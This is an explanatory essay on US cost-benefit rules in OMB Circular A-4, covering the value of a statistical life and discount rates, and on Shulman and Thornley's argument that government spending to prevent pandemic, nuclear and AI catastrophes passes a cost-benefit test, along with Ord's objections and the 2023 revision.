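# OMB Circular A-4 and the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

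## How US agencies valued lives and the future under the 2003 rules

The September 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to US agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, is in force. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the guidance, reinstated it in February 2025 in place of the 2023 revision.

Cost-benefit analysis, which US guidance calls benefit-cost analysis, compares a policy's gains and losses in money. For a policy that saves lives, analysts have to decide how much a lower risk of death is worth and how much less to count benefits that arrive later. Circular A-4 contains the federal government's answers for regulations. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley used standard US cost-benefit methods to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and disasters caused by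 artificial intelligence. The strength of their argument depends partly on which edition of the circular is applied.

### Which decisions the rules cover

Agencies must do this analysis under *Executive Order #12866*, a presidential instruction to the executive branch that Bill Clinton signed on September 30, 1993. The order requires an agency to assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including not regulating. The agency may propose or adopt a rule only on a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, and it should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another. "Justify" is a looser test than "exceed" because it leaves room for benefits that nobody managed to price, which the order also requires agencies to consider.

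The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews the results, but only for "significant" regulatory actions. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm such things as a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment or public health. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's plans, materially changes the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants or loan programmes, or raises novel legal or policy issues. Agencies must send OIRA some assessment of costs and benefits for every significant rule. For the $100 million rules, usually called "economically significant", as in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, the agency must also quantify benefits and costs as far as it can, do the same for the feasible alternatives, and explain why it prefers its own choice. Circular A-4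 is the manual for that fuller analysis, as OMB noted when it published the 2023 edition.

OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule, and the agency generally cannot publish it until OIRA clears it, waives review or lets the deadline pass. If OIRA sends a rule back, it must give its reasons in writing. The president, or the vice president on the president's behalf, settles any dispute that OIRA cannot.

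The circular is an instruction from the president's budget office to agencies, so Congress can ignore it, and can pass a statute that tells an agency to regulate without weighing costs at all. A company or citizen can't sue an agency for breaking Clinton's executive order, because he included a clause denying that it creates any right enforceable in court. Courts can still review the rule itself under other laws, and a careless analysis may weaken the agency's case. The order also excludes several kinds of rule, including most rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function. That exclusion covers much of what a government might do about nuclear war.

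Independent agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were also outside the system until February 2025, when the White House ordered them to submit their significant rules to OIRA. The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), as amended, still exempts the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy.

Some critics want OIRA to require analysis of fewer rules. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, in a piece excerpted by Speck (2026) in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, argue that the required analysis gives no useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules because it ignores their distributional and fiscal goals. That seems a fair complaint about rules meant only to move money from one group to another. It applies much less to rules meant to prevent deaths, because the analysis counts the deaths prevented as a benefit.

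A bigger complication for the catastrophe argument is that it mostly concerns government spending, such as on vaccine stockpiles, surveillance for new pathogens and research on AI safety. OMB covers spending programmes in a separate document, Circular A-94. An agency would follow A-4 if it required private laboratories to install better containment equipment, but A-94 if the government paid for the equipment.

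OMB revised Circulars A-4 and A-94 on the same day in November 2023 and has since withdrawn both revisions. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, restored the edition of October 29, 1992 for spending programmes. That edition gives less weight to future costs and benefits than the 2003 A-4 does. Its base-case discount rate, the yearly percentage by which agencies reduce future costs and benefits, is 7%, whereas the 2003 A-4 has agencies report results at 3% as well. Appendix C of A-94 lists separate rates for questions such as whether to lease or buy a building, where the benefit is fixed and agencies need only find the cheapest way to get it. OMB updates these rates when the interest and inflation assumptions in the federal budget change, as its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* explains.

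### Putting a money value on a small risk

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and that each would pay up to $1,000 to be rid of it. That sum is their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to obtain the benefit. Together they would pay $10 million. On average the hazard would have killed one of them, though nobody can know which one. So the group puts a value of $10 million on preventing one expected death, and economists call this figure the value of a statistical life (VSL). The sum for a single person gives the same answer:

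VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

Agencies then multiply the value of a statistical life by the number of statistical lives a rule would save. OMB's 2003 circular gives the example of a rule that lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people, saving two statistical lives a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is $20 million a year, or $10 for each person protected.

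The VSL is a rate at which people trade money against small risks, and it is a poor guide to how they value larger ones. A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone has agreed to die for that sum. Most people would accept no sum in exchange for their life, and someone facing certain death would probably give up everything they owned to escape it. In 2003, OMB told agencies that the term covers only small risks of premature death, and that it does not apply to an identifiable individual or to very large reductions in one person's risk.

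The VSL can still be applied to catastrophes, because that restriction only requires the change in each person's risk to be small. A policy that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points changes each person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone. That is ten times the risk in the example above, and someone who would pay $1,000 to remove the smaller risk may not have $10,000 to spare for the larger one. The VSL can therefore be used for a change of this size, but with somewhat less confidence in the result.

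The willingness-to-pay figures come mostly from wages. Economists compare jobs with different risks of death, using statistics to control for education, experience, industry and other factors. If workers in the more dangerous of two otherwise similar jobs face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more, the difference in pay implies a value of $10 million per statistical life. This evidence comes from choices people actually made, but those people may not have known the risks, may have had few other jobs to choose from, or may mind danger less than the rest of the population. Dangerous jobs also tend to be unpleasant in other ways, and it is hard to tell how much of the extra pay is for the danger.

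The main alternative is a stated-preference survey, in which researchers describe a small reduction in risk and ask people what they would pay for it. A survey can cover retired people, who have no wages to study, and risks that no employer pays anyone to take. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and they are bad at distinguishing tiny probabilities. They often offer about the same amount for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 as for one of 1 in 100,000, which makes the implied VSL nearly ten times higher in the second case. This is a problem for catastrophic risks, which have no labour market to study and whose probabilities are both small and disputed.

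In 2003, OMB let agencies choose their own value per statistical life but required them to defend it. OMB reviewed wage studies, studies of what consumers pay for safer products, and newer surveys, and reported that a substantial majority of estimates lay between roughly $1 million and $10 million. The choice of a figure within that range can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs in many cases, since preventing 100 deaths a year is worth $100 million a year at the low end and $1 billion at the high end.

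OMB also told agencies not to adjust the VSL for the age of the people at risk, because the evidence on how age affects willingness to pay was mixed. It told them to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report any effects abroad separately. The main calculation would therefore count only the American deaths from a global pandemic.

### Putting a present value on a later benefit

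A benefit that arrives in the future counts for less than the same benefit today. The formula is compound interest in reverse:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the benefit, r the discount rate, t the number of years until the benefit arrives, and PV the benefit's present value. At 7%, a benefit of $107 a year from now is worth $100 today.

The two rates in the 2003 circular are based on different assumptions about what a regulation displaces. The 7% rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital in the United States, including real estate and small businesses as well as corporations. If a regulation takes money that firms would otherwise have invested, society loses that return, so the regulation should yield at least as much. The figure came from A-94. OMB's earliest guidelines used 10%, and OMB lowered the rate to 7% in 1992.

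The 3% rate is for regulations that mainly affect consumption, for instance by raising shop prices. OMB based it on the return savers accept on government debt, which it used to measure how households trade consumption now against consumption later. Ten-year Treasury notes had yielded an average of 8.1% a year since 1973, or about 3.1% after subtracting annual consumer price inflation of 5.0%. Since most regulations displace both consumption and private investment, OMB asked agencies to present their net benefits at 3% and at 7%.

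Circular A-4 called for agencies to discount lives saved as well as money, which many people find repugnant. One reason it gave is a paradox about delay. Suppose that a $10 million project will save the same number of lives whenever the government carries it out, and that analysts discount the cost but not the lives. Delaying the project by a year then lowers its present cost without reducing its benefit, so waiting looks better than acting, both now and in every later year. The paradox shows that an analysis needs to treat lives and costs consistently, but it doesn't establish that the discount rate should be 7% or 3%.

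The effect of the discount rate is small over short periods but grows very large over long ones. The table shows today's value of a $1 million benefit at both 2003 rates and at the 2% rate that OMB made the default in its 2023 revision.

| Discount rate | Benefit arrives in 10 years | Benefit arrives in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $508,000 | $1,150 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $52,000 |
| 2% | $820,000 | $138,000 |

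Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit ten years away by a little under two-fifths. For a benefit a century away, the cut is more than 99%, which makes it worth about 120 times as much at 2% as at 7%. An argument for preventing catastrophes can therefore hold at almost any rate the government has used if it counts only deaths in the next decade, but not if it needs benefits to people alive in 2125 to have a large dollar value.

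In the 2003 circular, OMB acknowledged that people's impatience about their own consumption may be a poor guide to choices between generations, since later generations have no say in the decision. It also gave a reason for using the same discount rate throughout. If analysts apply a lower rate to distant benefits, a rule with immediate costs and distant benefits can look better merely because they waited a year to do the analysis.

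On the other side, the circular cited an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that needs no ethical premise. The right discount rate over the next hundred years is unknown, and the argument deals with this by averaging the present values that the possible rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a benefit of $1 million in a century is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $1,150 at 7%, for an average of roughly $185,000. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same result, while 4%, the average of the two rates, gives only about $20,000. The 7% rate has little effect because it adds almost nothing to the average present value. The further away the benefit is, the closer the effective rate comes to the lowest rate that has a real chance of being right.

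If a rule had important effects on later generations, OMB said the agency "might consider" a further calculation at a lower but positive discount rate, and noted that estimates from the 1990s ran from 1% to 3%. The agency still had to show its results at 3% and 7%.

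## Shulman and Thornley's calculation of what catastrophe prevention is worth

In March 2023, a few weeks before OMB published its draft revision of Circular A-4, Shulman and Thornley posted *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which issued the piece as a working paper (Shulman and Thornley 2024). Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) then included it in their Oxford University Press collection, *Essays on Longtermism*.

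Shulman and Thornley revised *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for the book and posted the new version on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. They updated a few inputs but did not change the main result.

The paper uses the rules that preceded the 2023 circular, though people often connect it with that circular because of the timing. It takes its value of a statistical life from the Department of Transportation, whose central figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. It uses OIRA's discount rates of 3% and 7%, citing a 2008 law review article by John Graham, who ran OIRA when the 2003 circular came out. The revised text keeps those rates and doesn't mention the 2023 edition, so it happens to match the version of A-4 now in force. The main calculation uses 7%, which is also the base-case rate for spending programmes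 under Circular A-94.

### How large they take the risk to be

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No such event has ever happened, so they can't estimate its probability from past frequency. They rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk over the next hundred years of an existential catastrophe, which is an event, such as extinction, that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of one from AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics at 3%, and from nuclear war at 0.1%. In a 2020 interview, he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, and Shulman and Thornley use this figure for nuclear war.

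If the three risks are independent, the chance of getting through the century without any of them is:

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

That leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. A constant risk of 1.85% per decade gives the same 17% over ten decades. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion people before then would kill at least five in nine. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

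Shulman and Thornley compare Ord's estimate of AI risk with others from 2021 and 2022, and forecasters have since revised such figures. Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI above 10% by 2070, while the median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave 5% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Estimates for nuclear war differ even more. Luisa Rodriguez combined the views of experts and skilled forecasters to get 0.38% a year for a war between the United States and Russia. That is nearly 4% a decade, about seven times the rate that Ord's 5% a century implies.

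The nuclear figure also depends on an assumption that Shulman seems to doubt. A full-scale war counts as a global catastrophe only if it kills 5 billion people, and most of those deaths would have to come from famine after smoke from burning cities cools the climate. Rodriguez estimated that such a famine would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Some researchers doubt that the cooling would be so severe, and Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower risk of nuclear winter and more successful emergency food measures, though still billions of deaths. The case for a serious risk doesn't depend on this assumption, because Ord's other two estimates still give about 13% a century, or 1.35% a decade, without nuclear war.

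### What the programme costs and what it is worth

Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of a ten-year programme for the US government. The largest item is pandemic preparedness, for which they double the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration's 2023 budget requested over five years. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens, would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. They add $80 million a year for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention, up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, and up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. The nuclear measures are cheap because many of them are policy changes, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert or keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

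The itemised spending totals $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised spending goes to pandemics and about 3% to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

They expect the programme to cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. The value of that reduction follows in four steps:

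1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Ten years of discounting at 7% reduces this to $646 billion.

So the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. For each American, the government would spend about $1,200 and the benefit would be worth a little under $2,000. The calculation assumes that the government pays the full cost on the first day and that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and both assumptions lower the result. It also excludes deaths abroad and any benefit from preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

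The main calculation gives no value to people who might live centuries from now. It does count children born before the catastrophe, so Shulman and Thornley also work out the share that belongs to people already alive. They find that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Taking 80% of $646 billion leaves $517 billion, still more than the cost. (The 2023 version had 79% and $510 billion.)

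Shulman and Thornley consider the inputs used so far too cautious. Their preferred estimate is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that estimate, the central VSL and a 3% discount rate, the ratio of benefits to costs rises above 20. The first and last rows of the table below are their figures, and the middle two apply the same formula to show which inputs account for the increase.

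| Cut in risk (percentage points) | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Ratio to $400 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |

Using more typical official values instead of the most cautious ones multiplies the benefit by about 2.5, and the 2023 circular's 2% discount rate would raise it slightly further. Assuming that the programme reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1 multiplies the benefit by five. The result therefore depends less on the rules than on a judgement about how well the programme would work, on which the circular gives no guidance.

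A common test in medicine is harder to pass. American health researchers often say that a treatment should cost no more than $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health). Adjusted for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s, that threshold is over $100,000. At $100,000, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point reduction at $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, it would be worth about half that, and the full programme would fail. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular moral significance, and that many of the individual measures would pass even at that threshold.

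The estimate also depends on the 5-billion-death threshold. If the catastrophe killed 1 billion people instead, each American's chance of dying in it would be one in nine, and a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in its risk would be worth only about $129 billion.

### The evidence for a 0.1-point reduction

None of those four steps uses Ord's risk estimates. The benefit depends on how much the programme lowers the risk, which Shulman and Thornley estimate with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call "a low bar".

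The thought experiment clarifies what a 0.1-point reduction means, but it isn't evidence that the programme would achieve one. The paper has no model of how a dollar spent on wastewater monitoring or AI research lowers the chance of disaster, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that a full defence would take more detail than a chapter allows. They also note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear policy measures listed in the paper.

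Ord's estimates help to judge whether the claim is plausible. On his figures, 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds would suffer a catastrophe this decade, and the programme would have to save one of them, which seems reasonable for $400 billion. But if the true risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate, fewer than two worlds in 1,000 are in danger, and the programme would have to save more than half of them.

The preferred figure of 0.5 points is much harder to defend. Ord's estimate of 3% a century for engineered pandemics comes to only about 0.3 points a decade, so even if the programme eliminated this risk, the $20 billion set aside for AI and nuclear weapons would have to reduce risk by another 0.2 points. Shulman and Thornley say the 3% is too low for their purposes, since a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects. Even so, 0.5 points is more than a quarter of the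 total risk they start from.

In the comments on *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord wrote that analysts usually frown on speculative estimates that drive a large funding decision, and that a programme that only just passes a cost-benefit test would not be a high priority anyway. Thornley agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem, but suggested that an unbiased one is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but nobody can check whether the estimate is unbiased, and people who design a programme tend to be optimistic about it.

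Ord raises a more damaging objection to bundling the measures together. A government can fund some parts of the programme without the others, and cost-benefit analysis involves checking whether each part is worth its own cost. If the package passes only narrowly on average, its weaker parts probably fail. If the programme cut each of the three risks by the same proportion, for a total of 0.1 percentage points, the paper's own numbers would make the AI work worth about $360 billion and the nuclear work about $180 billion, at a cost of $10 billion each. The pandemic measures would be worth about $105 billion but cost $300 billion.

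Shulman and Thornley's separate argument for the pandemic spending is probably the best supported in the paper, and it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, a risk of 1% a year, so the measures would need to prevent about a fifth of them. The benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, but the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has passed 1.2 million.

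Thornley mainly replied to Ord that the calculation is conservative throughout, and that on more reasonable assumptions each measure would plausibly pass on its own. He then wrote the paragraph with the 0.5-point estimate and the ratio above 20. The forum version marks this paragraph as an addition, while the revised text includes it as part of the argument. The paragraph answers Ord's objection for anyone who accepts the 0.5-point estimate, but Shulman and Thornley present that estimate as their own judgement and don't argue for it further.

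Ord also pointed out that the case doesn't carry over well to smaller countries. Britain has a fifth of the American population and a much lower official value for a life, about £2 million by his recollection, so he thought the programme would do some 25 times worse there. He seems to have been comparing that figure with the central US estimate of the VSL. The gap is narrower against the $7 million used in the main calculation, but Britain alone would still get back only about a ninth of a $400 billion outlay. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost. The revised paper gives the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a coalition. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they are in everyone's interest.

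### Why they want this test to guide politics

Shulman and Thornley both care about the distant future, and their paper is partly advice to people who share that concern. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known argument is that the future could contain an enormous number of people with good lives, so failing to bring them into existence would be an overwhelming moral loss.

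Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". If extinction is that bad, then even a minuscule reduction in its probability is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that took the argument literally might build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on things like Social Security, medical care and parks. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it, because voters would not put up with it for long. Cost-benefit analysis is less likely to meet this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay, and federal agencies already use it.

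Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis. The measures that do most to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save present lives cheaply enough to pass a cost-benefit test. Further spending would then achieve less, partly because the measures overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research could halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning system could halve the chance that an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. But if the early-warning system is already running, safer research would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point.

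In the example, returns fall by half, which is some way short of the "steeply diminishing returns" the argument depends on. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain after governments had funded every measure that passes the cost-benefit test, so their claim that the test achieves almost as much as a strong longtermist policy is a conjecture. Such interactions also make it risky to judge measures one at a time. Martin (2015) argues that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. This is a problem for a policy of funding every measure that passes.

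Some measures that longtermists want would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, mainly refuges, which are large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they have little value in a calculation based on present lives. Shulman and Thornley propose counting altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including any concern for future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

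The idea comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that people suffer a real loss when others override their moral commitments and that regulators should measure it. One precedent is a Department of Justice analysis of a rule on access to public buildings, in which the department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs might pay to make the buildings accessible. A standard objection is that people who care about the benefits to others also care about the costs to them, so the two concerns cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations would not be paying for the refuges.

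The $5 figure is an illustration, not a survey result. The paper cites a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, in which the share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. But people could agree that extinction is uniquely bad without giving up any money. A survey that asked how much they would pay to prevent it would be better evidence, though it would share the weaknesses of other stated-preference surveys.

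Ord rejected much of the political argument, including the charge that longtermism overshoots. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may demand of the present generation, just as people who value foreigners' lives equally don't conclude that their country must give everything away. In his book, Ord suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its annual output on protecting its future. That is about five times the share of American output that Shulman and Thornley's programme would take each year, but hardly ruinous. Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but objected that a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction it should demand for each billion dollars.

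Ord was also uneasy about the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He argued that voters elect politicians partly to lead, and that appeals to moral ideals have moved the public in ways that cost-benefit analysis, which bores or repels many people, never will. Thornley replied that the paper proposes a criterion for what governments should fund. Advocates may use longtermist arguments to win support for a measure, provided that the measure meets this criterion once altruistic willingness to pay is counted. Ord thought that, on this reading, the two sides were not far apart, and Thornley agreed.

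They still differ over how far politicians may go beyond what the public would pay for. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to that limit in private lobbying as well as in public, and to keep to it even after governments have funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test. Otherwise, they warn, people may suspect longtermists of planning to use the state against the interests of those alive today, and may shut longtermists out of politics.

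## The 2023 revision and what it changed for catastrophic risks

On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden asked OMB for ways to modernise regulatory review and promote "the interests of future generations". OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 on April 6, 2023, took comments from the public and nine peer reviewers, and issued the final text on November 9. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) lowered the default discount rate and mentioned catastrophes explicitly but briefly. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

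### How OMB arrived at 2%

OMB kept the method behind the old 3% rate, which uses the after-inflation return on 10-year Treasury debt, and applied it to newer data. For 2003 to 2022, OMB used the yields on inflation-protected Treasury securities. For 1993 to 2002, it subtracted consumer price inflation from the yields on ordinary Treasury notes. The average over the 30 years was 1.7%, which became the default rate in the draft.

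In the final version, OMB switched to another measure of inflation, the personal consumption expenditures index. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), OMB preferred this index because it better reflects how consumers switch to substitutes when prices change. It shows inflation about 0.3 percentage points lower than the consumer price index does, so the same Treasury yields imply a higher real return:

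1.7% + 0.3% = 2.0%

The discount rate fell mainly because interest rates had fallen, not because OMB had decided to give the future more weight. In *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the economist Danny Bressler (2023) made this point about the draft and warned that the rate would rise again if interest rates did. OMB planned to update the rate every three years.

OMB dropped the 7% rate, which represented the return on private investment that a regulation might displace. That return includes taxes, compensation for risk and profits from market power, none of which measures how much society values a later benefit. OMB instead asked agencies to convert costs and benefits that fall on investment into equivalent consumption, using a factor called the shadow price of capital, and then to discount everything at 2%. It suggested testing values for this factor from 1.0, for an economy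 where foreign capital freely replaces displaced investment, to 1.2, for one with no foreign capital.

In OMB's example, a rule costs $100 million in its first year and brings benefits of $50 million a year for five years. With a shadow price of 1.0, its net benefits are $138 million. With a shadow price of 1.2, they are $118 million if all the costs fall on investment and $185 million if all the benefits do.

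This change favours policies whose benefits come late. A shadow price of 1.2 raises the cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme by at most a fifth, however late its benefits arrive, whereas discounting at 7% instead of 2% cuts the value of benefits ten years away by nearly two-fifths.

The 2% rate covers the first 30 years, the term of the longest Treasury bond. For later effects, OMB provided a schedule of rates that declines from 2.0% to 1.1%. The schedule declines because of Weitzman's argument for averaging present values when future rates are uncertain, which OMB had cited in 2003 without making declining rates the default. A $1 million benefit a century away is worth $138,000 today at a constant 2% and $335,000 at a constant 1.1%, and a declining schedule gives a value in between.

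The 2023 edition of Circular A-94 added a risk premium to the discount rate for government spending programmes, which brought the typical rate to about 3.1%. The premium exists because many public investments bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Pandemic preparedness is most useful when things are going badly, and OMB cited it as a possible case where adjusting for risk would be similar to using a lower discount rate.

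### Lives, risk and people abroad

OMB let agencies choose and document their own methods for valuing a statistical life instead of setting a new value. It reported that agencies typically used central estimates of $10 million to $12 million as of 2022. The $7 million in Shulman and Thornley's main calculation is well below that range. OMB's draft had largely kept the 2003 edition's summary of research estimates, but the final version cut much of it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center quotes OMB's explanation that the economic questions were unsettled and that a summary would have limited value for agencies.

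A bigger change concerned risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. In 2003, OMB had let agencies ignore it by default. In 2023, OMB asked them to allow for it where it matters, by finding the certain loss that people would consider as bad as the gamble. If a person has a probability *p* of seeing their income fall to a fraction *α* of its usual level, one method is to multiply the expected loss by:

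{[p × α^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε)) − 1} ÷ (pα − p)

Here *ε* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and OMB's default for it is 1.4. The multiplier is about 1.6 for a 1% chance of losing half one's income and about 4 for a 1% chance of losing 90% of it. Preventing rare, severe losses is therefore worth much more than preventing small losses that average out to the same amount. The adjustment suits economic damage, such as the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost. It is less clear that agencies should apply it to deaths, because the VSL already measures what people would pay to reduce a risk.

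The 2023 edition also gave agencies more freedom to count effects on people abroad. OMB still expected many main analyses to focus on US citizens and residents, but it listed cases where an agency might include everyone. These included cases where doing so could encourage other countries to regulate the same hazard, and cases where effects abroad serve as a proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to measure. An agency that counted benefits abroad generally had to count costs abroad too, and to report the effects on Americans separately if it could.

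Bressler argued that pandemics fit this description. Lax biosecurity in one country can start an outbreak that kills people in every other country, so each gains when the others regulate. Counting lives saved in all countries would change Shulman and Thornley's result far more than any change in the discount rate. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, about 27 times the American total of 181,500. The benefit in dollars would increase by less if the agency valued foreign lives by what people in poorer countries would pay to reduce their risk of death.

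### Attempts to write extreme risks into the circular

Seven months before the draft appeared, *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) proposed amending A-4 to address catastrophic and existential risks. Phillips-Robins wrote that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value pandemic mitigation, bioterrorism prevention or the regulation of dangerous AI. Under the amendment, agencies would quantify the effects of such policies as far as they could. They would also have to make a detailed case in words, particularly where the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

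The main alternative was the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody can estimate their probability. Phillips-Robins objected that a policymaker who refuses to estimate a probability still has to choose, and that any choice, including doing nothing, assumes something about how likely the disaster is. The principle also doesn't provide clear guidance. For example, research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, so either banning or allowing the research could be the dangerous option.

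That is a good argument against the principle, but it doesn't give an agency any evidence for the probability it uses. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, proposed White House guidance for uncertainties that agencies cannot quantify. The proposal drew on the rules for environmental impact statements and was meant to have agencies discuss such uncertainties prominently instead of as an afterthought.

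Phillips-Robins wanted a case in words as well as numbers because the standard mathematics can give absurd answers about extinction. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe becomes infinite, so society should spend nearly everything it has to avoid even a small chance of one. OMB's formula for risk aversion has a similar problem. As *α* approaches zero, it implies that people would give up all their income to escape a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything.

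OMB added a footnote, rather than a section, about rules that might prevent a catastrophe. The footnote was already in the draft. For such rules, OMB wrote, "it may be appropriate" to consider the effects on people the catastrophe would hit immediately and also the long-run effects on others, including future generations.

In its comment on the draft, the institute now called LawAI, which had published Phillips-Robins's paper, welcomed the footnote but asked for a minimum time frame for every analysis and a clear statement that catastrophic threats count as important even when they are very unlikely. It suggested a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms, arguing that discounting assumes a resource can be invested to produce more later, and a destroyed resource cannot be. It also wanted OIRA to review any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, whatever the rule's cost.

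OMB adopted neither the minimum time frame nor the zero rate. It accepted that government may have to treat all generations equally, but said some discounting could still be right because later generations may be richer and a large enough catastrophe might prevent the benefits from ever arriving. The final text does say that "low-probability but high-impact effects may be important to assess", and that agencies should not shorten an analysis just because distant effects are uncertain. This partly gives LawAI what it wanted, but an agency that preferred to leave future generations out probably still could have.

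OMB's discussion of altruism is also relevant to Shulman and Thornley's proposal to count altruistic willingness to pay. OMB told agencies they need not measure general concern for others, but accepted that concern for particular people, or greater concern for some kinds of benefit than others, can change which policy is best. Concern for future generations seems to fit that exception.

### How much a programme must reduce the risk to break even

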